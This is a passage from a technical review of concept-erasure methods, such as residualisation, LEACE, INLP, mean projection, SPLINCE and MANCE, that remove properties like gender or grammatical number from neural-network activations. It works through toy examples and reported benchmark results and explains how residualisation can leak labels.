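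Sampling error explains only part of these figures. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser to the same activations they tested, which made the guarantee exact, logistic regression still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups. The medical evidence comes from one pair of properties, and only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung. However, in the broader experiment with faces, which covered 85 pairs of attributes, the detectors kept between 91 and 98 per cent of their original within-group advantage over guessing. Most of that advantage came from information that only the small neural networks could use.

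Residualisation did worse than leaving the activations alone. He and colleagues, who called it "orthogonalization", found that it raised the neural networks' AUROC within the diagnosis groups by between 0.066 and 0.142 compared with the original activations. A simplified case with the hospital's proportions shows how this can happen. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, and tubes don't affect the activations. The coordinate's average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Subtracting these averages changes its value for images of collapsed lungs to 0.12 if there is a tube and 0.89 if there isn't. The averages for images with and without a tube are now both zero, as the theorem requires, but among patients with a collapsed lung, tube status can now be read perfectly from the coordinate, whereas before it could not be read at all.

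He and colleagues propose removing the covariance within each diagnosis group instead of the total covariance. The detectors' AUROC within groups was almost the same as under LEACE, at 0.767, but a linear probe for collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, from 0.731 under LEACE. However, tube status is no longer linearly guarded in the dataset as a whole.

### Two linear classifiers in a row

Even when a linear classifier cannot detect a property, a second linear classifier can sometimes detect it from the first one's predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this for log-linear classifiers, which include logistic regression and its multiclass version. The multiclass version computes a linear score for each class, then applies a softmax, which converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

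Their construction uses four clusters arranged like the nouns in the table above, one in each quadrant of the plane. A classifier has four output labels with the weights (5, 5), (−5, 5), (−5, −5) and (5, −5). For the singular subject at (1, 1), the scores are 10, 0, −10 and 0, and the softmax gives the first label a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. Each of the other nouns gets its own label in the same way. A second, linear classifier can then recover grammatical number almost perfectly by adding the probabilities of the two labels that belong to singular nouns. Each of the four scores has the same average for singular and plural nouns, as condition 4 requires, but the exponentials in the softmax make the average probabilities differ.

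With only two output labels, a second classifier cannot recover the removed property from a linear classifier's output, at least for the simplified classifiers in Ravfogel and colleagues' proof, which can output only two fixed probabilities. The linear classifier chooses a label by applying a threshold to a linear score, and the second classifier can only keep or reverse that choice. A single linear classifier could therefore have recovered any property that the second one recovered.

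Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier's labels can reveal a property that has been removed from real activations. They used a linear eraser to remove gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then trained two classifiers together so that the first one's labels would reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. But in the experiments with two labels, classifiers trained to tell professions apart revealed much less about gender than classifiers designed to reveal it.

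The result undermines an argument, used by Elazar and colleagues among others, that a language model's output layer cannot recover a linearly erased property because the layer is linear. Each word's score is linear in the activation, but BERT chooses a word by comparing the scores of about 30,000 candidates, and that choice can depend on the property even if no candidate's average score does.

### Attempts to erase nonlinear traces

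Residualisation can be extended to equalise the spread of the classes as well as their means. Quirke and Belrose derived the smallest change that does this, called QLEACE, which applies a different linear transformation to each class. No predictor based on squares and pairwise products can then beat a constant guess, but the transformations can introduce new information about the class. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so images lie within a box, and each transformation skews that box differently. Two modern image networks, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned to exploit this. Their loss on the transformed images was high at first, but it dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the training data and ended below that of networks trained on untouched images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. A variant that applies the same transformation to every class avoids it but leaves some of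 the differences in spread.

Other researchers have used kernels to remove some nonlinear traces of a property. A kernel measures the similarity of two activations, and using one is equivalent to replacing each activation with a much longer list of features, such as all squares and pairwise products of its coordinates, and then erasing the property linearly from that list. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested this on gender in word and sentence embeddings. After ordinary linear erasure, a classifier with a kernel still identified gender more than 99 per cent of the time. Erasing with a kernel stopped classifiers that used the same kernel from identifying gender, but classifiers with other kernels still could.

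Linear erasure on an expanded list of features protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features, as *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains. Suppose the features are a value and its square. In one class, the value is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the other, it is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have an average value of 0 and an average square of 1, so a linear eraser has nothing to remove, but testing whether the square is exactly 1 classifies every example correctly.

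*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering a property unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. Information about the property could be present in the activations as if encrypted, so that nobody without the key could extract it in a reasonable time. Removing it without destroying everything else is probably at least as hard as extracting it. This is a worst-case argument, and nothing suggests that ordinary training encrypts grammatical number. But it does imply that tests with particular readers can never establish complete removal, since an untested reader might still recover the property.

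Two methods from 2026 go much further in practice than their predecessors. One, Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator, aims to make the activations statistically independent of the label. It trains a series of small networks to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion while preserving other information. This criterion sums squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the activation and label are independent. After each step, Obliviator rearranges the activations to make the next step easier.

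On BERT's activations, Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, reduced the accuracy of the strongest of several nonlinear classifiers to chance for both gender and race. The best competing method left it between 8 and 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator also lowered accuracy on the task the activations were meant for, such as predicting a person's profession. The drop was larger when Obliviator had no labels for that task, and smaller for activations from newer and larger language models. Obliviator's output can also have a different number of dimensions from its input, in which case it cannot go back into the network.

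That last point comes from *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which proposes a method that keeps the dimensions. MANCE trains a nonlinear probe and calculates how each activation would have to change to make the probe's prediction less certain. It then takes a small step, using only the part of that change that lies along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. This is meant to avoid activations that the model would never compute. Every eight rounds, MANCE trains a new probe on the edited activations, because removing one trace of the property may expose another. A version called MANCE++ first equalises the class means with LEACE and removes the largest differences in spread.

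Avitan and colleagues compared erasers in 39 settings, each pairing one of 13 language models with one of three properties to remove from its activations: the gender of the person described in a biography, the safety of a response, or sycophancy. They measured leakage as how many percentage points a newly trained nonlinear probe scored above the majority guess. They also limited the damage, measured as the drop in accuracy of a probe for one other property, such as profession. Of the erasers in the table below, INLP repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out the directions it uses, while IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations to its decision boundary. Each average covers only the settings in which the eraser stayed within the damage limit, and the number of those settings is in brackets.

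| Eraser | Leakage with at most 1 point of damage | Leakage with at most 3 points of damage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The comparison with Obliviator is less reliable than the others, because Avitan and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that it stayed within these limits in only 13 settings, where it left no leakage. Results also differed widely between properties, which the averages don't show. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy. Gender was the hardest of the three to remove without damage, because it is strongly correlated with profession.

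MANCE takes about eight minutes on a current data-centre processor, compared with seconds for LEACE, and no theorem guarantees what it removes. Avitan and colleagues tested it with only one type of probe, a network with a single small hidden layer, and they acknowledge that other methods might still recover the property. They measured damage only to properties for which they had labels.

### Which readers the guarantee covers

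The theorem applies when the model fitted to the erased activations is linear, such as an ordinary regression from them onto brain recordings. Condition 4 implies that the regression's predictions have the same average for every class, whatever it was trained to predict.

The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and BERT uses a smooth version of it. In the spread example, ReLU turns the singular values −1 and +1 into 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and the plural values −3 and +3 into 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.5. A single ReLU can therefore convert a difference in spread into a difference in means, which the next linear step can use. Attention contains a softmax and can also multiply one part of an activation by another. Such a multiplication could recover number from the four nouns in the subgroup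 example.

*LEACE* states that guardedness would show that a network cannot use a property if the class of predictors that fail were expressive enough relative to the network. Linear predictors are not expressive enough. The argument for using linear erasers on networks anyway is empirical. Many studies, including Hao and Linzen's intervention on subject number in BERT, have found that networks represent features along linear directions. If the later layers use a property only through such a direction, any nonlinear trace that remains will not affect them.

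In He and colleagues' experiments with faces, linear probes performed close to chance after LEACE, but small neural networks trained on the same erased activations still recovered the attributes with an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. These scores do not show that the layers above an erasure use the remaining information, because the small networks were trained on erased activations and frozen layers never are.

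## Projections that remove a property without knowing its label

Residualisation needs the label of every activation it changes, which is often unavailable. A language model generating text computes activations for words that no one has annotated. An employer who wants a CV screener to ignore gender may not know each applicant's gender. In such cases, researchers use an eraser that takes only the activation as input. They fit it once on labelled examples, then apply it to activations without labels.

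The erasers in this section have the form r(x) = Px + b. P is a matrix (768 by 768 for BERT) that maps one or more directions to zero, and b is an optional constant that can restore the average activation. The function takes little compute. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer*, a study of methods for controlling generative models, that engineers can merge it into the network's weights, where it adds no computation.

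### Projecting out a probe

The simplest eraser is single-direction ablation, which projects one direction u out of every activation x, leaving x − (u·x)u. This lowers the number of independent dimensions in which the activations vary (their rank) by one. Gaintseva and colleagues describe the method as the standard way to suppress an unwanted behaviour in a generative model.

How much of the property a projection removes depends on the choice of u. Early work on gender in word embeddings took u from pairs of words, for instance by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested such hand-picked directions on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors in which a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered accuracy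 to 80.7 per cent, while removing ten directions learned from labelled words lowered it to 54.4 per cent.

The direction a probe uses can be the wrong one to remove, as the first section showed. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that singular and plural nouns are equally common. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the plural mean minus the singular mean is (1, 3). Within each class, x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 9 respectively.

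The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance. This gives the weights (1, 1/3), the same direction as (3, 1). The probe relies mainly on x₁ because x₁ is less noisy, even though the class means are further apart in x₂. It classifies about 76 per cent of nouns correctly.

Projecting out (3, 1) changes the mean difference to

(1, 3) − 0.6 × (3, 1) = (−0.8, 2.4)

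where 0.6 is the dot product of (1, 3) and (3, 1) divided by the squared length of (3, 1). The new difference is 80 per cent as long as the old one. The original probe now gives every noun the same score, but a new probe along (−1, 3) gets about 67 per cent right.

More unequal variances make this worse. If the means differ by (1, 10) and the variances are 1 and 100, the best probe points along (10, 1), and projecting out that direction leaves 98 per cent of the distance between the means.

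Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, is Ravfogel and colleagues' response to the problem. It repeats the removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions that the probe's weights use.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and continue until no probe beats guessing the most common class.

Each INLP probe's directions are perpendicular to those of all earlier probes, so the rounds combine into a single projection matrix. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. In the two-coordinate example, the second round removes (−1, 3), the only remaining direction. Every noun ends up at (0, 0), so INLP has removed all other information along with grammatical number.

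Real activations have more dimensions than the example, but INLP removes many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, after which a linear classifier for gender scored 49.3 per cent. For BERT's activations on short biographies, which have 768 dimensions, they used 300 probes. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. This may not follow, because in the example INLP needed two rounds even though the class means differed along a single line. The number of rounds depends on how far the probes' directions lie from the mean difference, so it is poor evidence of how many dimensions a property takes up.

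Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give another reason why a probe's direction misses the difference between the class means. INLP's probes were often support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two classes. Only the points nearest that gap determine the direction, so the bulk of each class may have no influence on it, even though the bulk largely determines the class mean.

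### Projecting out the difference between class means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues' own method, mean projection, is single-direction ablation with u pointing from one class mean to the other. In the example, it projects out (1, 3), which removes the difference between the means in one step. By the theorem in the previous section, number is then linearly guarded. A property with k classes has k means, whose differences span at most k − 1 directions. Mean projection removes all of these directions, and there is generally more than one when there are more than two classes.

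On the GloVe gender task, Haghighatkhah and colleagues' mean projection method needed one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. The two methods hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well. A nonlinear classifier recovered it with 81.6 per cent accuracy after mean projection and 85.0 per cent after INLP.

INLP raised the correlation between the embeddings and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so it came from discarding dimensions. An experimenter who used INLP alone could easily have wrongly attributed it to removing gender.

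Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, since a few extreme activations can pull a class mean away from most of the class. The guarantee about loss still holds, but a threshold may then classify most examples correctly, as in the previous section's examples. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a centre point with a reasonable share of the class on every side. They prove a bound on how well this works, but computing the median exactly is too slow for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

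*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the same directions from Σ_XZ, the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by their singular values, which measure how strongly the activations covary with the labels along each direction. SAL projects out the top k. Shao and colleagues increase k until the next singular value is smaller than the largest by more than a set factor.

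If k equals the rank of Σ_XZ, SAL guarantees linear guardedness and, for a property with two values, is identical to mean projection, as *LEACE* shows. A smaller k can leave part of the property behind.

When Shao and colleagues removed gender from GloVe, taking out the first direction had no effect on a linear classifier, and accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent only after they took out the second. This is odd, because a two-valued property should need only one direction. It probably happened because they had not subtracted the averages beforehand. The decomposition then works on the class means themselves, and its first direction can be roughly the average of the two means, which carries no information about gender, with the difference between them second.

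RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, treats the removal as a game. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set a probe with weights θ against a projection P that may remove k directions:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(y, θ·Px)

The projection is chosen to maximise the error of the best probe for the label y. For squared error, the exact solution is to remove the covariance between the activations and the label. With two classes and centred data, that covariance lies along the difference between the class means, so the solution is again mean projection. The same analysis proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary, because the best regression probe generally points in a different direction from the covariance.

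Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for logistic regression. The set of projection matrices is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages, alternating gradient steps on the probe and on P. The user must choose k, and the result is approximate.

*LEACE*'s theorem later made the search unnecessary in principle. The theorem covers every convex loss, including logistic loss, so projecting out the mean difference is enough to remove a property with two values. In *LEACE*'s comparison on BERT's activations for biographies, RLACE, unlike INLP, came close to perfect erasure of gender with a small edit. LEACE's exact method took roughly a hundredth of RLACE's time.

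### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

Mean projection removes few dimensions, but it can change the activations more than necessary. In the example, it removes the direction (1, 3), which is close to the direction in which the nouns vary most for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Within each class, the variance summed over both coordinates is 10, and mean projection reduces it to 1.8.

Linear guardedness doesn't require that much damage. An eraser r(x) = Px + b guards the property exactly when P turns every column of Σ_XZ into zero. This condition fixes which directions P must flatten, called its kernel. It puts no restriction on where the flattened activations land, which is the range of P. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to make the mean squared change as small as possible. It has three steps:

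1. Whiten the activations: rescale and rotate them so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Project out, at right angles, the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels.
3. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, with x̄ as the average activation,

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_WΣ W (x − x̄)

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P_WΣ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Subtracting x̄ inside the bracket keeps the overall mean unchanged, a correction that SAL doesn't make.

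LEACE whitens with the covariance of all the activations together. In the example, whitening with the covariance inside the classes gives the same eraser and is easier to follow. It divides x₂ by its standard deviation of 3 and leaves x₁ alone, so the mean difference becomes (1, 1). The part of a whitened noun that lies along (1, 1) is (x₁ + x₂/3)/2 times (1, 1). Undoing the whitening multiplies the second coordinate by 3 again, which gives the amount to subtract:

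r(x) = x − (3x₁ + x₂)/6 × (1, 3)

The result always lies on the line through (0, 0) in the direction (1, −3). LEACE moves each noun to that line along the direction (1, 3), which meets the line at 37 degrees. An ordinary (orthogonal) projection would move each noun at 90 degrees to the line, so LEACE's projection is oblique.

Moving a point at right angles is the shortest way to reach a given line, but LEACE can choose a different line. In the example, the only linear combination of the coordinates with the same average for singular and plural nouns is s = 3x₁ − x₂, or a multiple of it. Any projection that guards number must therefore reduce each noun to s and then map s back to a vector. Mean projection maps it to s × (3, −1)/10.

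LEACE instead reconstructs the original noun from s as accurately as possible. The covariance of x₁ with s is 3, that of x₂ with s is −9, and the variance of s is 18. Regression therefore predicts x₁ as s/6 and x₂ as −s/2, so LEACE's reconstruction is s × (1, −3)/6. This minimises the squared error of each coordinate separately, so the answer is the same however the coordinates are weighted. *LEACE* proves that this holds for every distance that comes from an inner product.

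The table compares the erasers on the example. The mean squared change includes the movement of the class means, and residualisation appears for reference.

| Eraser | Distance left between class means | Mean squared change | Variance left within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 0 | 10 |
| INLP, one round | 2.53 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mean projection | 0 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
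| LEACE | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Residualisation | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

If the activations are centred and white, whitening does nothing and LEACE becomes an orthogonal projection along the mean difference. Gaintseva and colleagues proved this in 2026, and describe the usual difference-of-means ablation as a special case of LEACE. In the example, the activations are not white (the variances are 1 and 9), and the ablation changes the nouns about 40 per cent more than LEACE does. The usual formula also lacks the correction for the mean, so with uncentred activations it removes part of what all inputs have in common.

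LEACE removes as many dimensions as the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ has linearly independent columns, which is at most k − 1 for k classes. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance.

An oblique projection can lengthen an activation. In the example, it turns (3, −1) into about (1.7, −5), which is two thirds longer. When *LEACE* applied the method at layer after layer of a language model, the activations sometimes grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, the paper mixes LEACE's matrix with the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The mixture maps the same directions to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

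### An estimate in place of the label

LEACE and residualisation have a closer relationship than their formulas suggest. In the example both subtract a multiple of the class difference (1, 3). With z equal to 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, they are:

- residualisation: x − (z − ½) × (1, 3)
- LEACE: x − e × (1, 3), where e = (3x₁ + x₂)/6

The number e is a linear estimate of z − ½. Its average is correct for each class, ½ for plural nouns and −½ for singular ones, but its standard deviation within each class is about 0.7. The two methods can therefore treat individual nouns quite differently.

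For example, two plural nouns might lie at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Residualisation subtracts (0.5, 1.5) from both, which gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0). For the first noun, the estimate e is 1, twice the correct value, so LEACE subtracts (1, 3) and gives (0.5, −1.5). For the second, e is 0, so LEACE leaves it at (−0.5, 1.5). LEACE's errors cancel over the class, so both methods move the class mean to (0, 0).

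The correspondence holds for any number of classes. Let ẑ be the least-squares prediction of the labels from the activations. A few lines of algebra turn LEACE's formula into

r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ẑẑ⁺ (ẑ − z̄)

which is the residualisation formula with the predicted labels in place of the true ones. LEACE amounts to training a linear regression probe, then residualising the activations on the probe's output. The covariance Σ_ẑẑ corrects for the caution of least-squares predictions. In the example the plain prediction is (3x₁ + x₂)/18, whose class averages are only a third as far apart as the labels, and the correction multiplies it by three.

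LEACE changes the activations more than residualisation does because it doesn't use the label. For a property with two values, its mean squared change is that of residualisation divided by R², the share of the label's variance that the linear probe explains. Here R² is one third, so the change is 7.5 for LEACE and 2.5 for residualisation. The two methods should give similar results when a linear probe predicts the label almost perfectly, as with a noun's grammatical number in BERT. If R² is low, most of what LEACE subtracts is noise.

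*LEACE* also derives Oracle LEACE, the best eraser that can use the label. Of all erasers that leave the activations with zero covariance with the labels, it makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations. Its output is the ordinary least-squares residual plus a constant, which is the same as residualising without a ridge penalty and adding back the overall mean.

The proof treats each coordinate of the activation as a vector in a space of random variables, where the inner product of two variables is the average of their product. After centring, a coordinate has zero covariance with the labels when it is orthogonal to every label column. The nearest variable that meets this condition is the coordinate's orthogonal projection, which is the residual from a least-squares regression on the labels. Residualisation is orthogonal because it projects in the space of random variables, which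 includes the labels, while LEACE is oblique because it is restricted to the activation's own coordinates.

The difference becomes extreme when the property has many dimensions. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) constructed an activation from four independent factors. The property to remove was another vector of four numbers, with an exact copy of one factor and noisy copies of the other three. The noisy copies had correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 with the originals.

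Every direction of the activation then has some covariance with the property, so LEACE must remove all four dimensions and returns zero for every input, even though two of the correlations are weak. The least-squares residual keeps much more, because residualisation takes the noisy copies as input and subtracts only what they predict. If a factor has correlation c with its noisy copy, a linear regression on the residual can recover 1 − c² of the factor's variance, which is 51 per cent when c is 0.7 and 91 per cent when c is 0.3.

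Toneva and colleagues, for example, removed word embeddings from ELMo's context embedding. The joined word embeddings have far more dimensions than the context embedding, so exact LEACE would very probably have left nothing of it to compare with brain recordings.

Tello Ayala and colleagues propose removing only the directions whose correlation with the property exceeds a threshold. This keeps weakly related information but loses linear guardedness.

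### Gender and profession in biographies

The standard test for these erasers comes from fairness research. It uses nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicts the profession from BERT's activation for the biography. For each profession, researchers compute the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between the share of women in that profession whom the classifier labels correctly and the same share for men. The score is the root mean square of these gaps over all professions.

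*LEACE* erased gender from the activations by removing one of their 768 dimensions, then applied the existing profession classifier to the result. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, while the gap fell by more than half, from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

Retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but reversed part of the reduction in the gap, which rose to 0.158. This is probably due to the subgroup problem from the previous section, since the average activations of men and women can still differ among nurses or among surgeons. Retraining can tune the classifier's weights to those differences, which the frozen classifier's weights were not tuned to use.

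Ravfogel and colleagues had run the same kind of test with INLP and a retrained final layer. Accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent and the gap from 0.184 to 0.095. INLP therefore closed more of the gap than LEACE did after retraining, but lost several times as much accuracy. The comparison is not quite fair to either method. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession, so their version of INLP targeted differences within professions, which the *LEACE* experiment was not designed to remove.

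### Keeping what a task needs

LEACE makes the smallest change on average, regardless of what the activations are used for. If most nurses in the data are women, a small edit that removes gender may still remove much of the information that identifies nurses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters developed an eraser that preserves information relevant to a chosen task in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). They first called it SPLICE, but later papers call it SPLINCE.

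SPLINCE flattens the same directions as LEACE but adds a second condition. If y is the task label, such as profession, the erased activations must have exactly the same covariance with y as the originals:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Among the matrices that satisfy both constraints, SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. The calculation again whitens, projects and unwhitens, but the middle projection is now also oblique because its range must contain the task's directions. SPLINCE removes as many dimensions as LEACE.

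In the running example, suppose some task label covaries with x₂ and not with x₁. SPLINCE then gives (0, x₂ − 3x₁), which sends the mean difference (1, 3) to zero and preserves the task's covariance with x₂. LEACE would halve that covariance, and mean projection would cut it to a tenth. But SPLINCE has a larger mean squared change than LEACE (12.5 rather than 7.5), and it raises the variance of x₂ within each class from 9 to 18, because the new x₂ includes noise from x₁.

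Whether the differences between these projections matter depends on how the activations are used next. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections map the same directions to zero, a linear model trained afterwards on their output makes identical predictions, as long as its training has no regularisation and a unique best solution. In the example, SPLINCE, LEACE and mean projection all reduce a noun to s = 3x₁ − x₂ and differ only in how they write s as a vector. A newly fitted model can rescale s, so it gets the same information from each.

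The choice of range matters for a model trained with a ridge penalty, because the penalty discourages the large weights needed to amplify a coordinate that the eraser has shrunk. It matters most for frozen layers, whose weights were trained on activations of the usual size in the usual directions. Holstege and colleagues developed SPLINCE for these two cases, and report that it preserves task information better than LEACE and SAL on benchmarks that include the biographies.

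SPLINCE cannot protect a task whose whitened directions overlap with those of the property, because it would have to both remove and preserve the same direction. The result on associated properties from He et al., discussed in the previous section, also limits SPLINCE. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task by design, so if gender and profession are associated, some linear trace of gender within professions will generally remain.

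Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, address the overlap between the unwanted property and the task before erasing anything. They train a transformation of the activations that separates the two, then apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with a similar amount of the property left over. The separation requires an optimisation for each new set of activations, which closed-form erasers avoid.

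## How the removal leaks labels or takes too much

Residualisation subtracts an amount that depends on the label, so the residual can reveal the label more clearly than the original activation did. It also subtracts everything the labels predict linearly, including information about other properties that tend to occur with the target. Neither problem violates linear guardedness, so a new linear probe for the target will not detect either one.

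### A subtraction that gives the label away

Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.50 in class A and 0.52 in class B. If the classes are equally common, the best rule for telling them apart by this feature (guess B for a 1 and A for a 0) is right only 51 per cent of the time. Residualisation subtracts 0.50 from the feature's value for every member of A and 0.52 for every member of B.

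| Original value | Residual in class A | Residual in class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The four residuals are all different, so each one identifies the class with certainty. Both classes now average zero, as linear guardedness requires. But a decision tree, a classifier that compares one feature at a time with a cut-off, can still recover the class by comparing the residual first with 0 and then with −0.51 or 0.49. The residuals correlate with the original values at more than 0.999, so a researcher could easily overlook the change.

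The same thing can happen to any feature whose values lie on a grid, such as whole numbers or numbers rounded to one decimal place. Subtracting each class's mean shifts the grid by a different amount for each class, which reveals the class unless the means are exactly equal. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) simulated a 0/1 feature that was perfectly balanced between two classes and got an AUROC of 0.50 after the subtraction, no better than guessing. When they swapped two values in each part of the data, the AUROC rose to 1.00.

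Hamdan and colleagues studied the removal of confounds, such as age or sex, from medical data. They used the target itself as the strongest possible confound. They regressed every feature on the label that a classifier would later predict, subtracted the regression's predictions, and trained the classifier on the residuals. On a dataset of bank customers, where the task was to predict who would take out a term deposit, a small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the residuals.

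Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across customers before the regression to rule out the possibility that the subtraction had improved the score by removing noise that hid a real relationship. Shuffling destroys any real relationship with the target. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the subtraction. In their preprint, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) had reported 0.52 and 0.98.

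The preprint's second check used the regression's predictions as the features. If the subtraction only removes noise, these predictions should be no better at identifying the target than the original features. The predictions scored 1.0 and the original features scored 0.75. But when the target is its own confound, each prediction is a linear function of the label, so a perfect score follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about the data. The journal version omits this result.

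The shuffling result is much stronger evidence, and the effect was common. Across ten public datasets, removing the target improved the predictions of single decision trees on eight, random forests (which average many trees) on seven, small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. Linear models got worse, as expected. Hamdan and colleagues also simulated weaker confounds, with correlations to the target between 0.2 and 0.8. Removing at least one of these improved a random forest's predictions on five of the ten datasets.

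Continuous features can also leak if the classes' distributions differ in shape. Suppose 95 per cent of each class lies around 0, and the other 5 per cent lies at 10 in class A and at −10 in class B. The class means are 0.5 and −0.5, so subtracting them moves most of A to −0.5 and most of B to 0.5, although the two coincided before. In a simulation of this kind, Hamdan and colleagues found that the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58, with a similar rise on test data without the extreme values. Small leaks add up over many features. With 100 skewed features that had no relationship to the target, a random forest explained 23 per cent of the target's variance after the subtraction, compared with none when the features were normally distributed.

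Shuffling the features can miss this leak because it also destroys the differences in shape that cause it. In one simulation, the subtraction raised the share of variance explained from 29 to 42 per cent, but the shuffled features showed no effect. Shuffling within each class of the confound reproduced the increase. Hamdan and colleagues know of no test that can definitively rule out leakage.

Their medical example used 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. A random forest distinguished people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls with an AUROC of 0.71. Removing depression scores from the features raised the AUROC to 0.91, and even shuffled features gave 0.84 after the same removal. Depression scores correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, so the classifier was probably detecting depression, even though it seemed to have been corrected for it. *Pitfalls in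 using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) also reports that predictions improved after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. That improvement was small, though, and reduced noise might also explain it.

### Which readers are exposed

Researchers who residualise activations normally use the target as its own confound, which is the extreme case in Hamdan and colleagues' study. For example, they subtract part of speech and then train a new probe to predict part of speech. If the probe is nonlinear, it may detect a trace that the subtraction created. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on residualised data often extracted the property better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI advises against training deep networks this way.

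Activations rarely lie on a grid, but after a ReLU many coordinates are exactly 0, and subtracting the class means turns each 0 into a value specific to its class. Fixed word embeddings have a similar problem. "Sheep" has the same embedding whether it is singular or plural, but residualisation subtracts the singular mean in one case and the plural mean in the other. The two resulting vectors differ, so the residual reveals whether the word was singular or plural, which the original embedding did not.

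Linear guardedness prevents linear classifiers from recovering the property, and EleutherAI suspects that frozen layers are also fairly safe from leaked labels, because they cannot adapt to subtle artefacts. This is plausible for tiny shifts like those in the 0/1 example, but less so for "sheep". Residualisation moves singular "sheep" towards the plural nouns and plural "sheep" towards the singular ones, so later layers that read number along the line between the class means would get both wrong, even without adapting.

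An eraser that takes only the activation as input, such as LEACE, cannot leak labels this way, because it treats identical activations identically even if their true labels differ. Any probe's accuracy on the erased activations can therefore be matched on the original ones by applying the eraser and then the probe. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Erasure may still make existing information easier for a particular probe to find.

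In the 0/1 example, such an eraser has to map 0 and 1 to the same number, because the class averages would still differ if it mapped them to different numbers. This removes the whole feature, even though little of its variation was related to the class.

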